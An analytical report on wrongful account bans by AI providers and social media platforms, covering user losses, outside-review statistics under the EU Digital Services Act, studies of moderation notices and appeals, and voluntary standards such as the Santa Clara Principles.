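According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Chinese firms reportedly used overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs to get around Anthropic's ban, and the company responded by expanding its detection systems. An emigrant with a foreign passport, or a traveller on a VPN, can resemble someone hiding their location, so stricter detection will probably catch more of these people too.

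### What users lose

The table gives losses for which users or news outlets supplied an amount or a duration.

| User | Loss | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Belo | Claude for more than 60 accounts | Restored after 15 hours |
| Agricultural technology company | Claude for about 70 people | No reply after a day and a half |
| Developer with the instruction file | Plan costing €220 a month | Fee refunded, appeal unanswered |
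| Google AI Ultra subscriber | Use of a plan costing $249 a month | Still restricted after three days |
| Another post in the same Google thread | Antigravity | Restoration refused after three weeks |
| ChatGPT user banned on 9 July | More than 30 custom GPTs and over 15 agents | Appeal refused after two days |

The subscription is often the smallest part of the loss. Three days of a $249-a-month plan are worth about $25. Interrupted work can cost far more, especially in an organisation. If 70 employees lost their $30-a-month plans for a day and a half, a refund for that time would come to about $105. If each also lost two hours of work worth $50 an hour, the company would lose $7,000.

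Some losses remain even if the user switches to a competitor the same day. The ChatGPT user banned in July had spent three years building custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. 凤凰网 mentioned a user who had lost access to notes and diaries. Belo's Patricio Molina listed "integrations, skills, conversation histories" among the things the suspension had taken away or put on indefinite hold.

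OpenAI directed rvarella to its privacy portal for a copy of the data. A copy may not be enough for someone who built agents, because they ran on OpenAI's software and the user would have to rebuild them elsewhere. Zeppeli, who had moved to another provider, wanted OpenAI to delete the data but didn't know how to request this without being able to log in.

Bans also affect people who never had a dispute with the provider. The user banned in July had shown the agents to colleagues and friends, and says several of them had bought business subscriptions as a result. One Antigravity user wrote that the restriction had stopped conservation work for a non-profit. At the agricultural company, 70 people lost access to Claude, and the employee who described it suspected that one person's behaviour was the reason. If so, Anthropic may have been justified in acting against that person but not the others.

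When several services use the same login, a security flag can cut off more than one of them. Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He did not say that AI use had caused any of this, but his case is relevant because people use the same Google account for Gemini.

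Because Anthropic treated its products separately, the agricultural company's API keys kept working after the ban. The company was still paying for the API, and Anthropic sent it a renewal bill. But the company's administrators could not see the usage or billing, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

Several users describe distress. Rvarella wrote of being "desperate" and asked how anyone could disprove an accusation they didn't understand. The agricultural employee at first thought the ban was personal and tried to recall doing something wrong, then later wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered it. People who don't know why they were banned may start avoiding legitimate subjects, and their colleagues may do the same. Users wrote these posts to persuade a company to act, so they may emphasise the worst, but an accusation without details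 predictably causes anxiety.

### How far case reports can be trusted

A case report can show that a type of failure happens and how it happens. The admitted errors are the best evidence. OpenAI's June bug shows that a technical fault can suspend innocent users, and Belo's case shows that a false positive can cut off an entire company. The disputed cases are weaker evidence about whether the bans were wrong, but they are often good evidence about procedure, since a user can quote a contradictory email without knowing why the provider sent it.

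Programmers appear most often in these cases. The cases also often involve employees of banned organisations, people whose location or documents point to more than one country, and people whom a provider has linked to someone else's account. Their ordinary behaviour can resemble abuse. For example, a programmer running several agents produces traffic like a bot's, and colleagues on one company network may look like one person with many accounts.

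But programmers are also the people most likely to post on developer forums, where many of these complaints appeared. A retired teacher who lost a ChatGPT account might tell only a relative. The cases show that programmers can be wrongly banned, but not that their risk is higher than other people's.

Case reports cannot show how often wrongful bans happen. The cases described here are a tiny, self-selected group compared with the 42,000 bans that Anthropic alone reversed in the first half of 2026. A burst of complaints might follow a faulty update, a correct crackdown on resellers, or just a viral post that encouraged others to speak up.

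Counting news articles would exaggerate the evidence, because 每经网 and 新浪网 both repeated the same reply from OpenAI's support account and the same complaints about lost chat histories. The AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident monitor can also present disputed claims as fact. According to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), the February restrictions reached some people's broader Google accounts, which Google denies. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) treats the return of Belo's access as confirmation of a false positive, but Anthropic's own statement is much better evidence.

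Privacy concerns bias the public evidence in users' favor. OpenAI's support account tells people on its forum that it can't safely review individual bans in public. This is reasonable, because a public answer could expose what someone had asked a chatbot, and the person posting may not own the account. But a company that knows a user resold access usually can't say so, and readers hear only the user's version.

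Privacy doesn't stop a company from explaining a ban to the account's owner by email. A better argument for keeping that email vague is that a detailed reason shows fraudsters which signal to avoid next time. This is a serious concern with bulk registration or resale, where the operator will try again. The argument is much weaker when the cause is a browser extension that an honest user would remove if the company named it.

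## What independent review of social media suspensions finds

AI providers judge appeals against their own bans. Social media companies do the same, but their users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. These bodies have checked thousands of decisions, but very few concern closed accounts, because the companies rarely provide the evidence.

### Appeals decided by the platforms

Over about two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover decisions about both accounts and posts, and the Commission gives no separate rate for accounts.

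The total also combines very different businesses. By Maynard's count for the second half of 2025, the online shop SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided and Amazon in 67.1%. TikTok did so in 46.2%, Snapchat in 11.8% and YouTube in 9.6%.

YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it rarely admits them or that it gets many hopeless complaints. Some evidence supports the last explanation, since YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, and the risk of a penalty may discourage people with good cases.

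Some companies publish separate counts of closed accounts. Meta closed 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and classed 92% of the closures as automated, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). It attributed 37.2 million of them to "account integrity". Most of those were probably fake accounts, but Meta gave the same reason when it banned a Dutch woman who had spent five years building a profile for her dress shop. It restored her accounts after a journalist asked about them, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Because the category includes both fake and real accounts, the count doesn't show how often Meta bans real people by mistake.

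### What the Appeals Centre could review

The Appeals Centre has the most detailed figures on account suspensions of any outside body. When a user submits a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content at issue and checks the decision against the platform's rules. The table covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
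|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | About 12,400 | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |

The overall figure of 59% mostly measures missed violations rather than wrongful punishment, because nearly three-quarters of the decisions behind it concern content that a platform left up. Groups that campaign against hate speech also submitted over 1,000 of those cases, and they had presumably looked for posts that broke the rules.

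Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions. It could review only a few, and it overturned 25 of 56 suspensions by Facebook, 14 of 56 by TikTok and 6 of 20 by Instagram. These numbers are too small to rank the platforms. With only 20 cases, Instagram's 30% overturn rate is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

A larger problem is that the platforms determined which cases the Centre could review. The platforms' error rate in eligible account disputes could be anywhere from about 1%, if every suspension the Centre couldn't review was justified, to about 98%, if every one was wrongful.

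The 35% may well be too low for eligible disputes as a whole. A company can most easily supply evidence when one clear post led to the ban, and it has little reason to supply it in a case it expects to lose. It may also restore an account as soon as it hears of the dispute, which removes an obvious mistake from the count. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that 35.8% of completed cases of all kinds at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, ended with such an early correction.

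The Centre also excludes some of the bans that users most want reviewed, including those over child sexual abuse material and hacked accounts. Someone whom a platform wrongly accuses of sharing child sexual abuse material therefore can't get a decision there. The overturn rate for those accusations could be much higher or lower than 35%.

### Default decisions

If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user on procedural grounds. It made 7,378 of these, or 72% of all its decisions. The Centre made them without seeing the evidence, so it ruled for the user whether or not the ban was justified.

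Adding default decisions to the reviewed ones would raise the Centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%. An early summary combined the two when it reported that platforms had lost over three-quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 rulings. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* noted that this figure included cases where the platforms had sent nothing. Maynard's figure for all dispute bodies in late 2025, 85.5% against the platforms, also doesn't separate default decisions.

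User Rights has the same problem. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that outside review is needed, but the gap between the two percentages still shows how much procedure can inflate the overall rate.

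Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Because it withheld content in nearly every dispute, its failure to send content in a particular one is little evidence that its case was weak. That inference might be reasonable if companies withheld evidence only occasionally.

According to the Centre, some platforms say they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed were enough to identify it, and others send only the short description from the user's profile. Some argue that the law on these disputes doesn't cover repeated sharing of forbidden content. The Centre says this is incorrect. TikTok says it has engaged with the Centre through meetings and emails, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

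The rulings aren't binding, so a company loses little by withholding evidence, and a user can win by default but stay banned. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases.

### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram

Much of what is known about Meta's mistakes comes from journalists. In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had closed their accounts, often after falsely accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted wrongly banning Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It often reversed individual bans after the BBC asked about them.

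Instagram banned a former teacher in May under its child exploitation rule. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the ban. In late July, Instagram restored his account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta. If the BBC's understanding is correct, the moderator wrongly upheld the ban, so an AI provider can't assume that adding human review will clear nearly all innocent users.

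A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days under a cybersecurity rule. Other users feared the police would come to their homes. A false accusation of child abuse can cause this fear even if the company never reports the user.

The complaints continued in 2026 as Meta automated more of its moderation. By June, Meta was using large language models instead of people to handle roughly half of review requests, Wallace reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Meta aims to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

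In July, the New York Times described several owners of closed accounts, including a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected the couple's appeal and told them they couldn't request another. The organiser of a Juneteenth event lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human appeals, but the number of signatures isn't a count of wrongful bans.

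Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The new tools may be better, but the 13% is relative to the staff's error rate. If the tools also decide 15% more cases than the staff did, the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and admitted that the suspension was a mistake. The organisers could not log in for several hours after the page reappeared.

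Some critics suspect political bias. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. Individual cases can't show bias without figures on how often Meta closes other accounts that behave similarly.

Meta can provide quick human review under enough pressure. After Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat both presidential candidates equally, Meta said the steps it was taking included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Doing the same for every user would cost far more, but a provider could reserve rapid review for bans that interrupt a business or accuse someone of a serious crime.

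### What the EU database can and can't check

The EU's Transparency Database, which received about 630 million records from eight large social media companies in the second half of 2025, should help outsiders check what companies say about themselves. But Trujillo and colleagues found gaps between the database's records and the companies' own reports, so at least one of the two sources must be wrong or incomplete.

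Many records also arrived late. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was about 31 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was nearly 18 days. A researcher could easily miss a burst of wrongful bans by looking for it soon after it happened.

Account bans are particularly hard to study. Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues review found that the database has no explicit way to record some actions against accounts, and that companies often cite their terms of service without naming the provision the user broke. Someone comparing bans for fraud with bans for hate speech would have to guess which records belong in each group.

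Rates of bans per user can also be unreliable, because the user counts can be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. Google says privacy protections limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices.

Even complete, timely records wouldn't show whether a ban was right, because the database describes each decision but doesn't include the post or the account's history. It can, however, show when a company contradicts itself.

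### A case with the evidence available

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, published its first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, in June 2026. The Board upheld the ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

Meta chose the case, and users can't appeal bans to the Board themselves, so the outcome isn't evidence of how often Meta is right. But Meta answered all the Board's questions, which makes the case a good example of what a reviewer can do with the full record. The Board considered five posts, the account's earlier violations and the journalist's statement. The user did not give one. The Board also learned that Meta had restricted the account ten times and that the user was close to the limit for an automatic ban.

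With this information, the Board could judge the penalty and Meta's policies as well as whether the posts broke a rule. It found that a permanent ban was proportionate because the threats were severe and earlier penalties had not worked. It also found that two of Meta's pages gave different thresholds for the same penalty, and that Meta had no penalty for Instagram users between blocking live broadcasts and a permanent ban.

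Many of the more than 750 public comments came from other users who said they had never understood why they were banned or that Meta had rejected their appeal within moments. These users chose to write in, so the comments don't measure how common such experiences are. The Board argued that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process decides the case again from the same information. It recommended that users be able to explain their side in writing and that people review borderline cases.

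In December 2026 the Board took a second case, also referred by Meta. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta closed an account over its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders. The account had posted nothing else. The Board will have to decide how much a company can infer about a user's intentions from the account itself, a question AI providers also face.

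### How far the results apply to AI accounts

The overturn rates can't be applied to AI providers. The Appeals Centre's 35% comes from a small group of contested suspensions that an outside body reviewed, while Anthropic's roughly 10.6% comes from appeals it decided itself. The lower figure could reflect more accurate bans, stricter reviewers or weaker appeals. The dispute bodies' experience is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong when outsiders try to review a ban.

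Privacy is one obstacle to independent review of AI account bans. The Appeals Centre can sometimes read a public social media post through a link, without the platform's help, if the post is still up. An outsider can't do this with a user's chatbot conversation. The user can agree to share it, but it may contain details about a patient, client or colleague who has not agreed. The reviewer also can't rely on the user's copy, because the user may have left out the worst messages.

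A secure arrangement with the provider could solve much of this. In October 2025 the Appeals Centre criticised YouTube in particular for not cooperating, Black Belt News Network reported. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and begun to send it content.

The second obstacle is that an AI provider may ban someone for behaviour that spans months. The Appeals Centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, which works when one post decides the case. For example, a Romanian user got a TikTok decision reversed because the post that led to the ban did not degrade anyone from a protected group. But the last prompt in an influence campaign may be a harmless request for a translation, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would wrongly clear the account. A reviewer who saw only a novelist's most violent prompt could wrongly uphold a ban.

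Eder and colleagues write that some social media companies find it difficult to trace their decisions from start to finish and compile a user's past violations. An AI provider that wants outsiders to be able to review its bans would need to save the relevant flags, warnings and conversations together when it closes the account.

The third obstacle is that abusers can learn from the evidence which signals to avoid. The provider can prevent this by showing the reviewer everything and giving the user a summary. This is less fair than full disclosure, since users can't rebut details they never see, but it is much fairer than telling them only that they broke the terms. Meta's explanation of the No Kings suspension described the type of activity it had detected without giving the threshold, so a summary can be useful without revealing the whole method.

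The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the reason for the ban. The table suggests a minimum for several common grounds.

| Reason for the ban | What the reviewer needs to see | What the provider could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | The full conversation, including the model's replies, and the rule in force that day | The rule, the date and the subject |
| Repeated violations | Every flag and warning that counted, with the underlying conversations | A dated list of violations |
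| Link to a banned account | The shared details, the evidence against the first account and how often unrelated people share such details | The kind of link, without the other person's identity |
| Automated use or resale | Records of the timing, volume and source of requests | The type of activity and the software involved, if known |
| Age or location | The signal that raised the suspicion and any documents the user sent | What the provider suspects and which proof it accepts |

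In every case the reviewer would also need to know whether a person or software made the decision, and how often that method is wrong. The reviewer should hear from the user, who may have documents the provider has never seen, such as the security tester's contract with the client.

Outside review would also have to be faster for some users. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, while a company that depends on an AI model can lose a lot of work in one day. Google keeps Gemini API prompts for only 55 days, so it would have to preserve the records of anyone who disputes a ban.

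Making default decisions binding would give providers a strong reason to send the evidence on time. But it could also restore the account of someone planning violence because an employee missed a deadline. A provider could accept binding default decisions for bans over age, location or payment, where a mistaken restoration does little harm, and keep accounts closed in the most dangerous cases until a reviewer has seen the evidence.

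## Experiments and surveys on warnings, reasons and appeals

People accept a decision against them more readily if they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed this idea, known as procedural justice, in his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). It predicts that a banned user will accept the ban more readily, even after a failed appeal, if the company explains its decision and listens to the user.

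Fair procedure could also lead users to break fewer rules later, or help the company find and correct its mistakes. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a polite notice might satisfy a wrongly banned user even if the ban stays in place, and a user might still be furious after the company corrects its mistake.

The studies tested these effects on social media, mostly with removed posts, and none examined people banned by an AI provider. Their findings about later behaviour apply more directly to an AI provider's warnings and refusals than to its bans, because users who are warned or refused, like those whose posts are removed, still have an account on which they can change their behaviour.

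### How fair users think a decision was

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, and many remove posts without telling the users who wrote them. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues took random samples of new posts, waited at least three hours and wrote to users whose posts had been removed. About 8% replied, which left 907 usable answers. About 60% of these users thought the removal was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair. More than 40% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them.

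Only 360 of the users said they had received an explanation. These users were more likely to call the removal fair, with a standardised coefficient of 0.384 (0 would mean no association) after the researchers allowed for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. The association with willingness to post again was much weaker, at 0.088. Among users who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it were more likely to think the removal fair.

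Users who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair (−0.314), although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. People who try to follow the rules may feel more wronged when their post is removed. If AI users react the same way, a notice that only links to the usage policy will do little to help someone who had already read it. Clear rules were associated with a greater sense of fairness (0.170).

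A survey like this can't show that explanations cause people to feel fairly treated. Moderators who explain their removals may also make better decisions, and users would then be right to find those decisions fairer. The respondents were mostly young men, and the 92% who didn't reply may feel differently.

Appeals did less to improve users' opinions than explanations appear to. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs made people see automated decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which a better appeal form can't fix.

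This result is a problem for a company that offers appeals mainly to win users' trust. But it doesn't weaken the case for using appeals to correct mistakes, because an innocent user who gets an account back benefits even if they still resent the company.

Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a qualitative study, widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes trust. One complained that TikTok tells people only that they violated its guidelines, and that users don't know what happens after they click the appeal button. The notices quoted by people banned from AI services are often just as uninformative.

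### Later rule-breaking

The strongest evidence on later behaviour comes from Facebook. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from readers who keep the default settings. If it passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author.

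Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. They compared authors whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with authors who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so any difference in what they did next probably comes from the deletion and the warning. Facebook sometimes deleted comments below the threshold, for example after a complaint, and spared some above it. The researchers corrected for this as follows:

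effect of deletion = difference in later violations / difference in the share of comments deleted

First-time offenders whose comments Facebook deleted had 0.117 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next seven days than users whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold, who averaged about 0.23. The deletion and warning therefore cut later violations roughly in half, and the effect persisted over 28 days. The first-time offenders also wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 in the other group, but this drop was no longer statistically significant over three weeks or more. They seem to have gone back to commenting while breaking fewer rules.

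Facebook also suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day. Over 28 days, these users had 0.277 fewer violations, compared with 0.192 fewer for first-time offenders who got only a warning. The margins of error overlap widely, so the study doesn't show that a suspension deters people more than a warning does.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. Facebook sends a warning only when it deletes a comment, which may explain the difference, but the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. It also didn't measure whether users thought the decision was fair. The results therefore support telling people when they have broken a rule, but don't show whether a sense of fairness contributed to the effect. Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and gifts from Facebook helped fund West's laboratory.

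Studies of Reddit suggest that reasons help too. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed. In May 2026, the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business reported on a study of about 10,000 users in 40 communities, who broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received reasons or guidelines. Both studies are observational, so the results may arise because well-run communities explain more and also have better-behaved members. The Florida researchers also found that users learned from seeing other people's posts removed. Chatbot users can't see each other's refusals, so this effect wouldn't carry over to AI providers.

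*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested suspension warnings using random assignment, which gives better evidence of cause. The researchers identified 27 recently suspended Twitter users and 4,327 of their followers who regularly used hateful language themselves. They sent most of these followers one of six public warnings that their own accounts could be suspended, and sent a control group no warning.

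Before the experiment, about 7% of the average follower's tweets were hateful. A single warning reduced that share by 0.7 percentage points, or a tenth, for one week, but the researchers found no effect over a month. Warnings written to sound legitimate seemed to work best, reducing the share by perhaps 15% to 20%, while those that stressed what users would lose with their accounts had no clear effect. This fits Tyler's theory, but the differences between the messages were too small to be sure of. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had created, which had about 100 followers each. An official warning from Twitter might have worked better because users would believe it, or it might have provoked a backlash.

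Twitter itself tested an earlier intervention by asking randomly chosen users to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. According to *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), 20% fewer users in the prompted group than in the control group wrote five or more offensive tweets. The prompted group didn't send fewer replies overall. A chatbot's warning during a conversation is more like this prompt than a suspension notice, since the user can still change what they do.

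A fall in recorded violations is an improvement only if the users were breaking the rules. If a freelance security tester gets a mistaken warning and stops asking about exploits, the classifier will flag the tester less often. A study of this kind would count that as better behaviour, even though the warning deterred the tester from legitimate work.

### Human and automated moderators

*AppealMod* (2023) cites earlier research in which social media users ranked communication, especially with human moderators, among the three best ways to improve their ability to contest a decision. But explanations from people don't seem to work better than explanations from software. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, users who thought a bot had explained the removal found it no less fair than those who thought a person had. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explanations from human moderators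 were not significantly better than automated ones at preventing later removals.

In a larger and more recent study, *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million Reddit removal messages from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to post much less afterwards, keep breaking rules, or do neither, which they called compliance. The average probability of compliance was 0.078 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator team's shared account, and 0.045 higher than after one from an individual moderator.

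Users withdrew most after messages from shared team accounts. The researchers suggest that users can't tell whether a person or a program is behind such an account, so they feel unable to appeal. If the researchers are right, an AI provider's email from an unnamed "team" may have the same effect.

But bots and human moderators handled different kinds of cases. More than half of the bots' messages concerned simple account issues, such as being too new to post, and only about 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% of messages from shared team accounts. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, though human moderators may still have handled the harder cases of each type. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames, which will have misclassified some accounts.

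All three comparisons concern who delivers a decision, not whether a person or a program judges appeals more accurately, so they can't justify replacing human reviewers. Users may want a person mainly so they can explain something the system doesn't know. *AppealMod* notes that most appeal systems give users no space to explain their behaviour, and that users who get one defend themselves and add context. Such a space would let the security tester mention the client's permission, whether a person or a program reads the appeal.

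### Correcting errors

Even a fair reviewer can correct a wrongful ban only if the user appeals. If a is again the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed, then:

share of wrongful bans corrected = a × s

In a hypothetical example, if 40% of wrongly banned users appeal and half of them succeed, the provider corrects only 20% of its errors. If better notices raised the appeal rate to 60% and the success rate to 75%, the provider would correct 45%, and more than twice as many people would get their accounts back.

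The studies of Reddit, Facebook and Twitter don't provide either figure, because the researchers did not check whether the original decisions were right. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) summarises the nearest evidence, a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West. Of these, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how to, and others expected no reply. Users who did appeal complained of getting no instructions, no response or no human involvement.

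Nearly half of these people appealed, while Anthropic received 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in the first half of 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because people who answer a survey about moderation probably care more than most about what they lost, and many of Anthropic's bans may be of fake accounts. Still, the reasons users gave for not appealing were unrelated to guilt, so clear instructions and a reliable reply should bring in more appeals from innocent people.

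According to *User Appeals*, TSPA's guide for people who work in moderation, deliberate abusers are unlikely to waste time on an appeal, so most appeals come from people who sincerely believe the company made a mistake. TSPA presents this as professional experience, not data, but if it holds for AI providers, it is another reason to think that the earlier estimate of 1.2 million wrongful Anthropic bans is too high.

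More appeals also mean more work, and a company with too few reviewers may start rejecting appeals carelessly. *AppealMod* proposes adding friction to the appeal process to reduce moderators' workload. This can help if the extra step produces evidence. For example, asking users what they were trying to do takes an honest person a few minutes and gives the reviewer new information.

### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

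The main objection to giving detailed reasons is that they show abusers which signals to avoid. Each detailed notice then makes the provider's detection system a little less effective, which harms other users.

Professionals can often find the reason for a ban without being told, which weakens the objection. Suppose an operator's fake accounts share 16 traits, such as a card, a network or a pattern of activity, and one of these triggers the ban. A detailed notice would reveal the trait at once, but an operator who gets a vague notice can still find it in four rounds by opening a new account with half of the remaining traits each time and seeing whether it survives. An honest user with one account can't run this test.

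In practice, providers combine several signals and may wait before they ban, which makes such tests slower and less reliable. Vague notices therefore slow organised abusers somewhat, but they confuse honest users more than the professionals they are meant to stop.

Zhou and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rules or learned to get around them. In most of these studies, either would appear as a drop in violations. The Reddit studies counted later removals, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who learned to phrase threats in a way the system missed would appear to have reformed. Yildirim and colleagues counted tweets containing words from a fixed list, but users could also avoid those words. To tell the difference, researchers would need people to read a sample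 of later posts that no system had flagged.

Zhou and colleagues found that longer removal messages were associated with more repeat violations, and that this association was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account issues. These users kept getting caught, so the finding does not support the objection that long explanations teach people to evade detection. The researchers think that a long justification can provoke people. Moderators may also write more to users they already expect to cause trouble.

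It also matters whether the reason reveals how the violation was detected. On Reddit, explanations typically tell users which rule they broke, such as a ban on spam or a required format. The research gives some support for doing this, but it doesn't test notices that disclose how moderators detected the violation. An AI provider can usually state the rule without revealing its detection method too. The exception is a ban for linked accounts, where the detected link is itself the accusation, so the objection to giving reasons is strongest there.

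A provider could test the objection on its own bans by randomly sending half of the banned users its usual notice and the other half a notice that specifies the rule, the date and the conduct. It would exclude the most dangerous cases from the test. Nobody would get less information than they do now. Because more detailed notices may change who appeals, the provider should count restored accounts per ban instead of per appeal.

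Anthropic restored 3.7 accounts for every 1,000 it banned in the first half of 2026. An experiment would need about 100,000 bans in each group, or roughly three days of bans at that period's average rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4.5. It would need more if many of the banned accounts were linked, because linked accounts tend to share the same outcome.

A detailed notice might also help guilty users write a more convincing appeal, so reviewers who don't know which notice each user received should then check a sample of the restored accounts. To see whether the notices helped abusers return, the provider could search for new accounts belonging to users in both groups, and repeat the search once its detection improves.

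## What voluntary standards, platform law and contract law require

Under the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard, companies should give banned users specific reasons, a chance to reply and a human reviewer. Human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched the principles in 2018, and a broader coalition revised them in 2021. Twelve large companies, including Google, Apple and Meta, have endorsed them.

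Endorsing the principles creates no legal duty, and they were written for services where users publish content. But they cover temporary and permanent account suspensions as well as removed posts, so most of them also make sense for an AI provider.

### How the providers measure up to the Santa Clara Principles

Under the principles, companies should report how many accounts they suspended, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. They should break these numbers down by the rule violated and by country or region, ideally every quarter. Anthropic publishes the three totals, but only twice a year and without a breakdown. OpenAI breaks its figures down by violation, but only for the EU. Google publishes nothing comparable for Gemini.

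The principles also ask companies to report how many accounts they restore on their own initiative after noticing a mistake. To comply, OpenAI would have had to disclose how many users it wrongly suspended in the fault of 5 June 2026. The principles also ask companies to report the accuracy of their automated systems, and they encourage outside audits, which could catch wrongful bans that nobody appealed.

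Under the principles, a notice should give the specific clause that the user broke, how the company detected the violation and how to appeal. The user should still be able to read the notice after losing the account. None of the three providers commits to all of this. A Gemini developer was told only of a "violation of Terms of Service", which would not meet the requirement to give the specific clause. Companies may make exceptions for spam, phishing and malware if their rules describe those exceptions, so a provider could follow the principles without explaining bans to the operators of bulk fake accounts.

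Under the principles, someone who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal, consider any new information from the user and give reasons for the outcome. The provider should also give a timeline and let the user track progress. Google mentions a human reviewer only for a second appeal, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that someone new will review the case. The principles also suggest faster appeals for urgent cases, such as political posts during an election. A company whose whole staff has lost access has a similar claim to priority.

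### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU has turned several of these recommendations into duties. The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some of its duties apply to all intermediary services, a broad category of companies that transmit or store information or help people find it. Hosting services, which store information for users, have additional duties. Online platforms, which also make that information available to the public, have further duties, although small companies are mostly exempt from the platform duties. The table follows the text published by the Council of the European Union.

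| Article | Main duty | Services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms, enforced diligently, objectively and proportionately | All intermediary services |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for a ban | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 20 | A free internal complaint system, not run solely by software | Online platforms |
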